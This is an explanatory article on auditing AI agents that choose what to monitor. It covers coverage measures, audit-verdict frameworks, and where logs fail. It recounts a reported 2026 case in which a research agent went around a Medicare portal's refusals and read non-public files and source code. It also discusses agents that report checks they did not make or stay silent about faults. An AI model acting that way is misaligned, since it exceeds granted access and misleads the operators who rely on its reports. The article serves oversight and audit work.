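# Auditing an AI agent that decides for itself what to monitor

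## What there is to audit when an agent chooses what to watch

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things like open web pages, query databases or run commands, and chooses its next step based on the results. A *monitoring agent* is an AI agent that watches an environment, such as a company's servers, a set of websites or a stream of data, and chooses for itself what to observe and what to report. It does this for an *operator*, the organisation that runs it and is accountable for it. *Auditing* such an agent means reconstructing afterwards, from evidence, what it observed, did and reported, and judging that against stated rules.

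On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research agent opened non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent had trouble finding the figure, discovered a way into the non-public part of the service, and then read system information and source code while still looking for the figure. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the press that the portal had refused the agent's requests and the agent had gone around those refusals. In *How we will do better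 for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it had not authorised the access.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the break-in, drawn from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal between four and five in the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for security tips from the public, and staff found the message the following afternoon. The government's systems had not detected the intrusion either. So for almost eight weeks neither side knew about it, although OpenAI had the records that its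 reviewers later used to discover it.

Even then, the account changed. The September email to the agency said the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords, keys and the like). But the statement OpenAI published at the end of the month, as reported by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. Perhaps the reviewers had found more in the meantime, or perhaps somebody had misread the record the first time.

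This was not strictly a monitoring agent, since OpenAI had asked it a question rather than told it to keep watch. But it was hard to check for the same reason monitoring agents are. OpenAI knew what task it had set, but the agent chose which sites to open and what to do there, and OpenAI could learn about those choices only by looking at what the agent did.

### The observe-and-report loop

A monitoring agent works in a loop. A timer, an alert from another system, or a message from a person starts the loop. The agent then chooses a source, reads it, interprets what it read, acts or does nothing, and at some point reports.

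An agent's model only takes in text (sometimes images) and produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, does everything else. It passes the model's tool calls to other systems and returns the results. Suppose a timer fires at two in the morning. The harness gives the model its instructions and perhaps some notes from earlier runs. The model writes a request to open the status page of a booking system. The harness fetches the page and adds its content to the model's *context*, the text from which the model produces its next output. If the page shows slow response times, the model may request the server's error log, send an alert, restart something, or go on to the next system. The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message or the harness stops it.

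The *transcript* is the record of one such run. It contains the messages, the tool calls, their results and, if the operator keeps it, the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or call a tool. The transcript records the steps of the loop very unevenly. A choice of source appears as a tool call, a reading as a returned result, and an action as another tool call. Interpretation appears only in the chain of thought, which may not be a full or accurate account of how the model arrived at its choice. When the agent stays silent, the transcript has no separate entry for that. An agent that read an error message and judged it harmless can produce the same sequence of tool calls as one that read the message and never took it into account.

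Microsoft sells a cloud operations agent that covers much of this loop. It investigates incidents in a customer's systems, runs tools and, depending on its mode, waits for a person's approval or acts alone. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of event that the product logs automatically. The log includes every tool call with its input and output, every call to the model, every approval or rejection by a person, and whether the agent handled each incident autonomously or under review. Events from the same request share an identifier, so an auditor can follow the request from the user's message through the tool calls to the response.

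That is a good part of a transcript, but it has gaps that matter for an agent with discretion. Microsoft presents the log as a way to see what the agent did "when, and why", but the fields it documents for a model call are names, a conversation thread and counts of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), with no field for the reasoning. The incident entries cover only incidents that the agent handled. If the agent never picked one up, the auditor would have to find it somewhere else, for instance in the alerting platform that first recorded it.

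### Why an agent's coverage needs measuring

A fixed camera shows what its position, lens and recording hours allow. A scheduled probe, a small program that sends the same request to the same addresses at fixed intervals, is just as predictable. An engineer who sets one to test 200 addresses every five minutes can work out before switching it on that it will make 57,600 tests a day, 288 for each address. Cameras and probes can break, so somebody still has to check that they ran. But as long as they work, their settings determine their *coverage*, the share of what they should watch that they actually observe.

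A monitoring agent's settings determine much less of what gets checked. The operator can write "watch these 200 services" into the instructions, but the agent decides at each turn which service to open, partly based on what it has just read. It may check a system with a noisy fault forty times in an afternoon and never check a quiet one, then distribute its checks quite differently the next day under identical instructions. This freedom to choose is also the reason to use an agent. A probe that tests whether a page loads will pass a page that loads but lists the wrong clinic's opening hours, whereas an agent that reads the page may catch the mistake. In return for the agent's judgement about where to look, the operator loses the ability to deduce coverage from the configuration and can only count, afterwards, what the agent observed.

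### Four layers and the failures between them

It helps to distinguish four things. The *world* is the actual state of the services, sites or data at a given time. The *observation* is the content that entered the agent's context, not all the content it could have read. The *action* is whatever the agent did through its tools. The *report* is what it told the operator in alerts, summaries or answers to questions.

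A single tool call can belong to two of these layers. The OpenAI agent ran commands on the Medicare server to read from it, and according to the company's email to Services Australia, the agent also created a small test file there and read it back. Monitoring can also change the system being monitored. For example, an agent that restarts a failing server before reading the error log may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

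The failures that an audit looks for are mismatches between the layers. Call R the set of observations the operator required, each one a source together with a time window; P the set it permitted; and O the set the agent made. Then

coverage = |R ∩ O| / |R|

that is, the number of required observations the agent made, divided by the number required. Anything in R but not in O is a case of *not looking*. Anything in O but outside P is a case of *looking where it should not*, which is what happened at the Medicare portal. An agent can do both on the same day, and a high score on the one says nothing about the other.

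The other two failures concern the report. *Seeing and not reporting* means that the agent had evidence of a reportable event in its context but didn't mention the event in any alert or summary. To establish this, the auditor needs the content that the tool call returned, not only a record of the call. The example values in Microsoft's documentation illustrate how much an agent ordinarily leaves out, where one call by an agent named for daily reports takes in 29,828 tokens and puts out 871. Since the agent has to omit nearly everything, the auditor has to determine whether it omitted anything the rules required it to include.

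*Reporting falsely* covers two kinds of statement that need different evidence. "All the services were available last night" is a claim about the world, so the auditor must test it against the world or an independent record of it. "I checked all the services last night" is a claim about the agent's own work, which a complete transcript can settle. If every service was running but the agent checked only half of them, the first statement is true and the second is false. An operator who looks only at outcomes will not notice the false statement until something breaks in the other half.

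None of these failures requires an intention to deceive. An agent may fail to look because a tool returned an empty page without an error, or because the list of remaining services had dropped out of its context. It may look where it should not because it is pursuing a legitimate task and the limits exist only as a sentence in its instructions, with no barrier behind them. The Medicare case, on OpenAI's telling, was of this kind. A relevant line may sit in the middle of several thousand routine ones, and the model may class it with the rest. False reports have an innocent route too. A language model produces text that fits what came before, and after twenty-nine summaries with the sentence "all services checked", the thirtieth is likely to contain it whether or not the work behind it was complete. (How often models do report work they have not done is something researchers have measured.)

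An innocent explanation doesn't make a failure less serious for the operator, who acts on the report either way. It also doesn't rule out deliberate deception. An auditor can therefore start by establishing whether a service went unchecked or a summary was false, without deciding anything about motives. Whether the agent misled its operator on purpose is a harder question that needs its own evidence.

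### Audit and live monitoring

The agent watches the services, and a prudent operator also watches the agent. Live monitoring of the agent means checking its behaviour while it runs, so that a person or a program can step in. An audit examines that behaviour afterwards, when it is too late to stop it.

OpenAI's experience gives some support to live monitoring. The company said its present systems would have caught the June activity and paged a team for urgent review, though this is its own assessment. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now goes off when a model under test uses the internet in an unforeseen way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that he credited this alarm with enabling the company to tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48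 hours. That comparison may be weaker than it sounds, because The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* also dates an intrusion into a New South Wales government website to June. If Kwon meant that intrusion, the 48 hours ran from when it was discovered, not from when it happened.

Live monitoring surely shortens the delay in detecting some failures, such as an attempt to open a forbidden site, which is visible the moment it happens. A missed check has no such moment. If a service is due for a daily check and nobody has checked it by noon, that becomes a failure only when the day ends. Alarms also respond only to conditions that somebody thought of in advance. OpenAI went back through its earlier runs only because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. Reviewers could examine the June runs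 with this new question in mind because the records already existed.

Going back through the data is expensive, though. The News International puts the data under review at 50 petabytes and the cost at more than US$500,000 a day, with AI systems doing much of the sifting. The law is moving towards quicker disclosure. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November Albanese accepted a recommendation to make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents; reporting had been voluntary until then. This requirement would have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's finding and its email, but on its own it would not have shortened the eight weeks before the finding, because OpenAI could not report what it had not yet noticed.

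### An invented example: 200 hospital services

Imagine a hospital group with 200 online services, such as appointment booking, laboratory results, prescription renewals and staff rosters. The group runs a monitoring agent for 30 days and requires it to check every service at least once a day. By the end, the agent has recorded 12,000 checks in its own log and sent 60 alerts and 30 daily summaries. In each summary, it reported that it had checked all 200 services.

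This sounds thorough. The rule demands 200 × 30 = 6,000 daily checks, and the log holds twice that number, an average of two per service per day. But the total fixes only the average. Each of the following patterns adds up to 12,000 checks:

| How the agent spread its checks | Required daily checks made | True summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Every service twice a day | 100% | 30 of 30 |
| 199 services every day, one service never | 99.5% | 0 of 30 |
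| 100 services four times a day, the other 100 never | 50% | 0 of 30 |
| Every service four times a day on 15 days, none on the other 15 | 50% | 15 of 30 |

An operator who has only the total cannot tell these months apart. In the second pattern, every summary is wrong about a single service, which may be trivial or the one that carries laboratory results to the emergency department.

A more serious problem with the 12,000 is that the agent wrote the log itself. An entry that reads "checked prescription renewals, 03:14" is therefore another statement by the agent about its own work, and it belongs with the summaries in the report layer. It is evidence of an observation only if something outside the agent's control, such as the harness or the prescription server, also recorded the request and the response. It is also unclear what a "check" is. The agent may have received an error, or received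 a page and read no further than the heading.

The 60 alerts also don't show how many faults the agent missed. Even if all 60 were correct, the agent could have caught every reportable fault that month or missed a third of them, depending on whether the services had 60 faults or 90. The hospital group can't work out the total from the alerts, so it has to get that number from a source other than the agent.

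## Deciding which questions the audit must be able to answer

Whether the hospital group can audit its agent depends on what it wants to find out. With a log of service names and times, the group can count checks but can't tell whether the agent ignored an error message. So it has to choose its questions before it decides what to log, and phrase them so that it could answer them from a record.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) says that a claim about an agent is auditable only if somebody specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to audit, whatever the logs contain, and "The agent monitors all our services" is only slightly better. An auditable version might be: "From 1 to 30 September, the agent requested the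 status page of every service on version 2 of our service list at least once a day, and the network gateway logged a successful response each time." (The gateway is ordinary software that all the agent's requests pass through and that the agent can't control.) This claim is narrower because it leaves out whether the agent understood the pages, but an auditor could find it to be false. Agreeing on the claim in advance also stops the operator from choosing, after seeing the logs, whichever meaning of "monitors" the logs happen to support.

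Suppose the group sets four rules for September:

1. The agent checks every service at least once a day.
2. The agent never opens patient records.
3. The agent reports any outage it sees within 15 minutes.
4. The agent gives a reason for every service it skips.

### The five parts of a verdict

What would an auditor need to reach a defensible verdict on rules like these? Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from an office agent that reads customer records and then emails somebody information that the recipient should not have had. They write the auditor's finding as a verdict with five parts:

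V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is whether the action complied with a stated rule, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the record's protection against tampering. The context can change the finding. For example, the agent may have first tried to send a different email, been blocked by a policy check, reworded the message and then obtained a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or a way around the block.

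Each part has two metrics, one for whether the evidence exists and one for its quality or cost.

| Part | Does the evidence exist? | How good or costly is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Action | *Action coverage rate*: share of policy-relevant actions with at least one field in the record | *Record fidelity*: average share of the necessary fields that the record holds for those actions |
| Context | *Lifecycle phase coverage*: share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the auditor can identify | *Gap burden*: total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
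| Compliance | *Structural policy decidability rate*: share of rules that the record can settle | *Audit detection latency*: time from a violation until the record is sufficient to establish it |
| Responsibility | *Attribution completeness*: share of actions that the auditor can trace all the way back to whoever started them | *Attribution chain depth*: average number of links recovered |
| Integrity | *Integrity strength*: a four-level scale from no protection to digital signatures | *Verification cost*: time it takes to verify the whole record |

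The pairs matter because one number can look perfect while the other is poor. Suppose reconstructing a check takes five fields: the service, the time, the exact request, the response code and the returned content. If the harness logs all 12,000 of the agent's checks but keeps only the service and the time, the action coverage rate is 100% and the record fidelity is 2/5, or 40%. Similarly, two runs can both have 90% phase coverage even though one is missing a single step and the other is missing a thousand.

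Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds the operator has chosen. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe how slow or laborious the audit is, not whether it is possible.

### Comply, violate or undecidable

The framework covers *structural* rules, which a program can check against the record, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". The check has three possible outcomes: comply, violate and *undecidable*. An undecidable result means the record lacks the information needed to tell whether the agent kept or broke the rule, so it shouldn't count as a pass.

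Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if even one field needed to decide it is missing from the records of every step that could bear on the rule. The proof is that a decision requires each necessary field to appear somewhere in the combined records of those steps.

They call this "not a deep result", but in practice it means that logging more events of the same kind doesn't help. If the hospital group's log has no field for returned content, nobody can tell from it whether the agent reported every outage it saw. Going from 12,000 checks to 12 million wouldn't change that, because every new entry would lack the same field. For the same reason, auditors can't use the log to check any other rule that depends on what the agent saw.

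The proposition sets only a minimum, because the pool counts a field as present if even one entry contains it. If the harness had saved the content of just one page out of 12,000, the outage rule would pass this test, but the auditor would know what the agent saw on only one occasion. It's safer to check that every step the rule covers has the necessary fields.

Some necessary fields are easy to overlook. The entry "The agent opened file 88213" doesn't show whether the agent opened a patient record unless the log also identifies the file as one. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that findings of this kind need two things that a bare action log omits: the category of the thing involved and the relation between events on which the answer depends. For the outage rule, that relation is between an alert and the observation that prompted it. An alert about the booking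 system at 03:20 might concern the outage that the agent saw at 03:10 or an earlier one. Janssen's argument rests only on logic so far. Janssen has designed an experiment to test it with panels of experts but has not reported results.

Auditors of medical privacy dealt with the same problem well before AI agents. Garg, Jia and Datta wrote an algorithm for checking hospital logs against HIPAA, the US health privacy law, in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011). The algorithm treats each fact as true, false or unknown, checks whatever it can, and outputs the remaining conditions for the auditor to check when more information arrives. They estimated that a program could check every condition in 17 of the law's 84 clauses on transmitting information, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24.

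The unknowns in such a log have different remedies. Some need a longer log. If the agent sees an outage at 23:50 on 30 September and the log ends at midnight, the auditor needs the entries up to 00:05 to tell whether the agent reported the outage in time. Others need a person's judgement, such as a HIPAA clause that depends on whether the hospital believed that a death was suspicious. If nobody recorded a field and no other source has it, the information can't be recovered.

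### Measures for looking and for staying silent

The framework counts only actions that took place, so it doesn't account for checks that a monitoring agent failed to make. A database query counts as an action, so a recorded check raises the score, but a missed check can't lower any of the scores. If the agent checks 100 of 200 services and the harness records every action, the action coverage rate is 100%. Nian and colleagues also define the rate as 100% when no policy-relevant action occurred, reasoning that nothing is missing from the record. That's sensible for an agent that sends emails, but it would also give a perfect score to a monitoring agent that did nothing for 30 days.

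The operator therefore needs measures, such as coverage, that are based on its own requirements. It also needs to know for what share of observations the record includes what the agent actually received.

Deliberate silence needs measuring too. An agent may decide not to check something, or it may check and decide that what it saw isn't worth reporting. For the skipped checks, the operator can calculate

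explained skips = skipped checks with a recorded reason / all skipped checks

where "skipped" means required but not made. In a month when the agent never checks 100 of the services, it skips 3,000 required checks. If the record contains a reason for 2,400 of them, the result is 80%, and the auditor is left with 600 gaps that could be decisions, crashes or oversights. A similar measure works for reports: of the observations that might have been reportable but led to no alert, the share for which the agent recorded a decision to stay silent.

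*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues for recording such decisions. From the outside, an agent that stopped because it correctly recognised that it lacked authority looks just like one that crashed. The paper proposes recording, for every deliberate pause, the time, the blocked tool, the unmet condition, the user's message, what the agent did to recover and how that turned out. The equivalent record for a skipped check would include the service, the day, the reason and when the agent tried again. The reason is still the agent's own statement, so an entry such as "service under maintenance" doesn't prove that there was any maintenance.

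### Why "never" needs more evidence than "once"

One trustworthy log entry is enough to show that the agent opened a patient record, even if the operator has lost the rest of the month's logs. To show that the agent never opened one, the auditor has to know that no such entry is missing.

Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories with the same records. Suppose the agent made only permitted reads in one history. In the other, it made the same reads but also read a patient's file and left that read out of its log. The two logs are identical, so any method that uses only the log gives the same answer for both, and every answer except "undecidable" would be wrong for one of them. To tell the histories apart, an auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the gateway's, and this works only if the gateway records accurately and the agent can't bypass it.

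Checking a running program against formal rules involves a related asymmetry. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) explains that observing a program can show that it has broken a rule of the form "bad things never happen", but generally can't show that it keeps the rule, because it may still break it later. An audit of September is easier in this respect because the month is over, though its record may have gaps.

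For duties, the asymmetry is reversed. To show that the agent checked all 200 services every day, the auditor needs 6,000 trustworthy entries, one for each service and day, but other entries can be missing. To show that the agent skipped laboratory results on 14 September, the auditor has to rule out a lost entry. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent may email documents only with a person's prior approval. The firm has lost an hour of its approval log, so nobody can tell whether an email from that hour had approval. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a finding in its own right instead of calling the email a violation.

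The same problem applies to whole phases of a run. If the record contains no review of the error logs on a given night, either the agent didn't do one or the harness failed to record it. Nian and colleagues concede that their phase coverage metric can't distinguish these cases, and they class this as an open measurement problem. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. A review that found nothing would then still leave two entries, and a start without an end would suggest an interruption. If both markers are missing, the auditor still can't tell whether the review was skipped or went unrecorded, unless the markers were due at known times or numbered consecutively.

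*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for networks of devices that report to a central checker. The checker can't tell a device with nothing to report from one whose messages somebody is blocking. If a device sends nothing during a period, the checker can't safely rule out a violation that only that device would have seen. It needs at least one message per device per period, and one containing the number of the device's latest event is enough. If that number is 188 and the checker has only 187 events from that device, one is missing.

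Kekatos and colleagues use the term "silent false all-clear" for cases where a checker reports no violation but suppressed evidence would have shown one. They consider this worse than a missed detection because the recipient can't distinguish it from a clean result. Their core result assumes that each device reports its own events honestly. An auditor can't assume that of the agent, so the harness should write the markers and the agent shouldn't be able to change them.

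### The fields that each rule needs

The table applies all this to the hospital group's rules. The last column assumes that the harness logs every request and response code but that the operator doesn't store the returned content.

| Rule | Fields the record must hold | Without returned content |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every service daily | Dated list of required services; service, time and response code of each check | Decidable, if any successful response counts as a check |
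| Never opens patient records | Source and data category of everything the agent read; evidence that no read is missing | Undecidable, except for violations that the address gives away |
| Reports any outage it sees within 15 minutes | What each check returned; a definition of "outage"; times of checks and alerts; a link from each alert to a check | Undecidable, except for outages that the response code gives away |
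| Gives a reason for every service it skips | Dated list of required services; checks made; service, day and reason for each skip | Decidable |

With all these fields, the decidability rate is 100%. Without the returned content, it falls to 50% in a month when no address or response code reveals a violation.

Those exceptions let the auditor prove some breaches of these two rules, but they can't confirm that the agent kept them. A request to the patient database proves a breach, but an error log whose address looks harmless may also quote a patient's file. A response code for "service unavailable" reveals an outage, but a booking page that loads normally may carry a banner saying that bookings are down.

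Even the two decidable rules depend on how the group defines a check. If a check counts only when the agent received the real page, not an empty one or a login screen, the auditor can't decide the daily-check rule without the page content. The auditor can't decide the skip rule either, because without that content they don't know which services the agent skipped.

If the audit log stores everything, it will contain a copy of any patient file the agent opens. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs create privacy and surveillance risks, and recommends extracting only the minimum evidence that a dispute requires. The group could have the harness label each response as containing patient data or not and then discard the text. The group could then check whether the agent followed the patient-records rule, as far as the labels are accurate. But it could use the labels to answer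 only questions that somebody thought of beforehand, whereas OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in by going back to old records with a new question. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full content for a limited time under restricted access, and the labels for longer.

### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose stating the result on a short form, the *Auditability Card*. It has six questions, one for each part of the verdict and one about missing logs. For the hospital group, without stored content, it might look like this:

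| Question on the card | The hospital group's answer |
|---|---|
| What policy-relevant actions does the system record? | Every tool call, with request, time and response code; no returned content |
| Which phases does the record cover? | Start and end of each run; skipped checks; no decisions to stay silent about something seen |
| What rules can a program check? | Daily checks and reasons for skipping; the other two are undecidable |
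| What responsibility chain is available? | The agent and the run, but not the instruction or earlier note that led to the action |
| What protects the record from changes? | The harness writes it and the agent cannot edit it; no signatures |
| What happens when logs are missing? | The gateway's log still shows requests, but not what came back |

The card describes only what an audit could establish, so the group has to report separately what the agent did. Suppose that over 30 days the agent checked 199 services every day and never checked the remaining one, and the record gives no reason for the omission. The group would report that the agent made 5,970 of 6,000 required checks, which broke the daily-check rule, and skipped 30 without a reason, which broke the skip rule. It would give no verdict on patient records or outages.

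It is still unclear how far operators can rely on the framework. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully audited any deployed system by measuring all five parts and reaching a verdict. Their evidence comes from tools they built themselves and from open-source projects, and they have no formal proof that five parts are enough. They also give no guidance on thresholds, so an operator has to decide alone whether, say, a 90% decidability rate is acceptable. They don't show how to combine logs when several organisations each hold part of them, which would affect a hospital group whose laboratory system belongs to an outside supplier.

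The restriction to structural rules is probably the most serious limitation for a monitoring agent. "Report any outage" becomes a structural rule once somebody defines an outage precisely enough for a program to recognise one, but "Report anything that looks wrong" is not structural because it calls for judgement, which is a main reason to use an agent instead of a scheduled probe. Nian and colleagues describe it as an open problem to determine which rules about meaning a program could ever check from a record, and how much more detail the record would need.

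## Recording what the agent saw and did

No single log can supply every field the hospital group's four rules need. The group can record its agent in four places: the agent's own transcript, the harness or a gateway in front of its tools, the operating system and network underneath, and the systems the agent contacts. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) recommends combining such records. In its design, the user's side, the agent and each outside service record their own part of an interaction, and a shared identifier links the entries. An auditor then doesn't have to trust any one recorder completely.

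### Four places to record

| Place | What it captures | What it misses | Cost | Can the agent write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript | Text the model received, its tool calls and messages, any reasoning the vendor releases | Failed attempts that the harness handled; text the harness cut; what a script did | Low, since most products already keep one | Yes: it writes its own messages, and it can edit the file if its tools reach it |
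| Harness or gateway | Each attempt, with time, response code and full response | Traffic that bypasses it; how the model interpreted a page | Moderate: engineers must route all tool calls through it | No, if it runs under a separate account |
| Operating system and network | Programs started, files opened, connections, amounts of data | Text inside encrypted connections; the purpose of a request | High: large volumes that take specialists to read | No, unless the agent has administrator rights |
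| Systems contacted | Requests that arrived, the account used, the response, any changes made | Whether the response reached the model; activity elsewhere | Little storage, but a different format for each system | Each request adds an entry; administrator rights may let it edit them |

In many products the harness writes both the transcript and its own log. The transcript contains what the model received, so it is the only direct record of what the agent observed. The harness log contains what the harness fetched, including any text it cut before passing a page to the model.

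An agent that can run commands can do a lot of work inside one logged call. Suppose it writes a short script that requests all 200 status pages and prints "all up". The harness logs one command and a two-word result. A network log, or a gateway that all traffic must pass through, shows whether the script made all 200 requests or stopped early, say after 150. The transcript shows that the model read none of the pages, which is a problem if the group wanted its judgement about them.

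The network log normally lacks the text of a page because browsers and servers encrypt their traffic. The group can have its gateway decrypt the traffic, but then the gateway handles passwords and patient data in readable form.

How much an auditor can rely on a log also depends on who writes it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, lets an agent write its own records at the lower levels of trust. At the higher levels, it recommends a separate recorder with its own signing key, such as a process that runs alongside the agent and intercepts its actions, an external monitor that receives notifications of them, or a gateway. The external monitor is only as independent as whatever sends the notifications, because an agent that sends them itself can leave some out.

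Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That is true of the software, but the operator who controls it may have one if the log is embarrassing. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't handle an operator who colludes with every recorder, or an outside service that refuses to record.

### One check in four records

At 03:14 on 14 September, the agent checks the prescription renewal service, which returns an error. The harness waits ten seconds, tries again and receives a 60-kilobyte page. It passes only the first 20 kilobytes to the model to save space in the context. The omitted part includes a notice that no renewals have reached the pharmacies since midnight, and the agent sends no alert.

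The transcript contains one request, the first third of the page, and the agent's comment that the service is working normally. The harness log contains both attempts with their response codes, the full page and, if the developers included one, an entry recording that the page was cut. The network log contains two encrypted connections to the service's address, with about 60 kilobytes received on the second. The service's own log contains two requests from the agent's account, and its delivery queue shows that the service has sent nothing since midnight.

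An auditor who read only the transcript would think the page showed no problem. If they read only the harness log, they would find the notice and might conclude that the agent saw an outage and kept quiet. The two logs together show that the notice never entered the agent's context, so the agent didn't break the rule about reporting outages it sees, and the group should fix the page limit. Neither log can establish that renewals had really stopped, so the auditor needs the service's own records to check that.

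Those records are useful only if the agent has its own account. If the night staff's scripts share that account, the service's log can't show whether the agent or a script sent the request that arrived at 03:14. For public websites, the operator usually can't get the server's log, so the best independent record is the gateway's.

### The usual gaps

In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026), two Intel engineers, measured how several kinds of gap arise in practice. They built a prototype recorder and applied it to the transcripts of 45 real sessions with a coding agent, which contained 20,577 tool executions between April and October 2026. All the sessions came from one developer using one product, so the rates may be quite different for a monitoring agent, but the causes are not specific to coding.

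The simplest gap is between what the agent requests and what it completes. Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 never succeeded. A recorder that logged edits when the agent requested them would show those 40 as done. The prototype avoids this by matching each request to its completion and marking the request as acknowledged, rejected or timed out. A hospital group that counted requests as completed checks would likewise overstate its coverage.

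Sharif's format requires an entry before an action as well as after it, but only for certain actions of high-risk systems, such as those that change something outside the agent. Reading a status page changes nothing, so the recorder may log the check only afterwards. If the system crashes before then, no trace of the attempt remains. For a monitoring agent, it makes sense to log reads beforehand too.

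Besides a ten-second delay, retries and fallbacks can hide old content or a change of model. Some tools return a saved copy when they can't reach a page, so the agent can read yesterday's page and report that the service is healthy today. The record needs to show where the content came from and how old it was. A harness may also switch to another model when the usual one is unavailable. Sharif's format makes the model's name optional, so a log can conform to it without showing that a weaker model did the night's checks.

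In large monitoring jobs, the main agent often delegates part of the work to other agents, called *subagents*. If four subagents check 50 services each, each subagent has its own transcript, and the main agent's transcript contains only the summaries they sent back. An auditor who reads only the main agent's transcript has no record of the checks themselves. Sharif's format therefore gives each parallel path its own session and requires the parent's record to identify that session.

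Without such a reference, an auditor might try to match sessions by time, but Khan and K S found that this works badly. They traced 24 pairs of sessions in which one session read files that the other had last written. A rule that linked two sessions if one started within ten minutes of the other's end identified only six of these pairs. The median gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days. They matched file locations, not contents, so some of the 24 links may be spurious, but timing alone clearly missed most of the connections. A monitoring agent that leaves notes for its later runs creates the same kind of link.

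Restarts cause another gap. Operators often run agents in *containers*, isolated packages of software whose local files can disappear when the system replaces a container after a crash. The transcript may be one of those files, so the harness should send each entry to outside storage as it is written. Under Sharif's format, an agent that resumes after a crash must add an entry documenting the gap, and a monitoring system should close any session that ended without a closing entry. Those entries help date the gap, but they can't restore the missing entries.

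A log can also remain on disk but fail to load in the software that displays it. Khan and K S considered log viewers that, after a restart, go back only 24 hours or load only two mebibytes (about two million bytes) of each transcript. Of the 45 sessions, 19 lasted longer than 24 hours, and 48.1% of the transcript data lay beyond the size limit. A monitoring agent that runs for 30 days would exceed such limits early in its run.

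*Summarised context* is harder to notice because it doesn't cause a crash. When a long run no longer fits into the model's context, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. The agent may read an error message at 03:14, but when it writes the daily report at 07:00, its context may contain only the line "overnight checks normal". Saving only the latest context loses the error message, but if the operator saves only the full history, the auditor may assume that the model could still see the message at 07:00. The record needs to include both versions, as well as the exact text the model received on each call.

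The operator can't always log the agent's full reasoning, because several model vendors withhold the raw chain of thought and send a summary, an encrypted block or nothing. The operator can log what arrives, but the full reasoning, if anyone keeps it, is in the vendor's records. Sharif's format has an optional field for a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the reasoning, but this doesn't help an operator who never receives the text.

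### What an auditor has to infer

Even a log with no gaps leaves out some of what an auditor wants to know. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do and why, distinguishes three ways a connection between two events can enter the record. The software that runs the agent can log it directly (*instrumented*), a person or a model can judge afterwards that the events are connected (*inferred*), or the agent can claim that they are (*declared*).

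For the hospital group, the connection "the harness passed this page to the model" is instrumented. The connection "the agent sent the alert because of this page" is inferred if an auditor works it out and declared if the agent wrote it in the alert. Wang and colleagues consider declared connections the weakest, and they include the chain of thought among them.

They also don't treat the order of events as a connection, so timestamps can't provide the alert-to-check link that the outage rule requires. A page can influence a decision without justifying it. For example, an agent might restart a healthy server because of an outdated error message, and the log would correctly show that it had read the message first.

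Another part of the Soei study shows how much an inferred record can vary. Khan and K S wrote a program to classify 893 episodes in which the coding agent changed code and then handed control back, using the logged actions to determine whether it had checked its work. The first version classified 42.1% as unchecked. Khan then read random samples of 30 and found that the program had missed some checks, such as scripts that didn't look like tests. With only the rules for recognising a check changed, the final version classified 25.1% of episodes from the same sessions as unchecked. Correcting for its remaining errors gave 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%.

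The prototype also recorded that a check had run, but not whether it passed, so a failed test counted as verification. Even with failed tests counted, the agent ran no check between editing files and marking the item as completed for 186 of the 322 to-do items it completed after an edit (57.8%).

An operator buying a recorder can't yet rely on a test score to show that it captures all these connections. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the complete chain of provenance, meaning where an agent's output came from and what led to it. A benchmark for one part, such as whether citations support a claim, rarely includes the correct answers needed to test another. The survey started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, with no independent second reviewer, so it may have missed a suitable benchmark. Much of the work it covers on observing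 agents had not yet been peer-reviewed.

### Why re-running the agent cannot replace a record

Giving the agent the same instructions again and watching more closely is no substitute for a complete record, because the environment will have changed. If the prescription service has recovered by morning, for example, the agent will find a normal page and correctly report that all is well, but the auditor still won't know what it read at 03:14.

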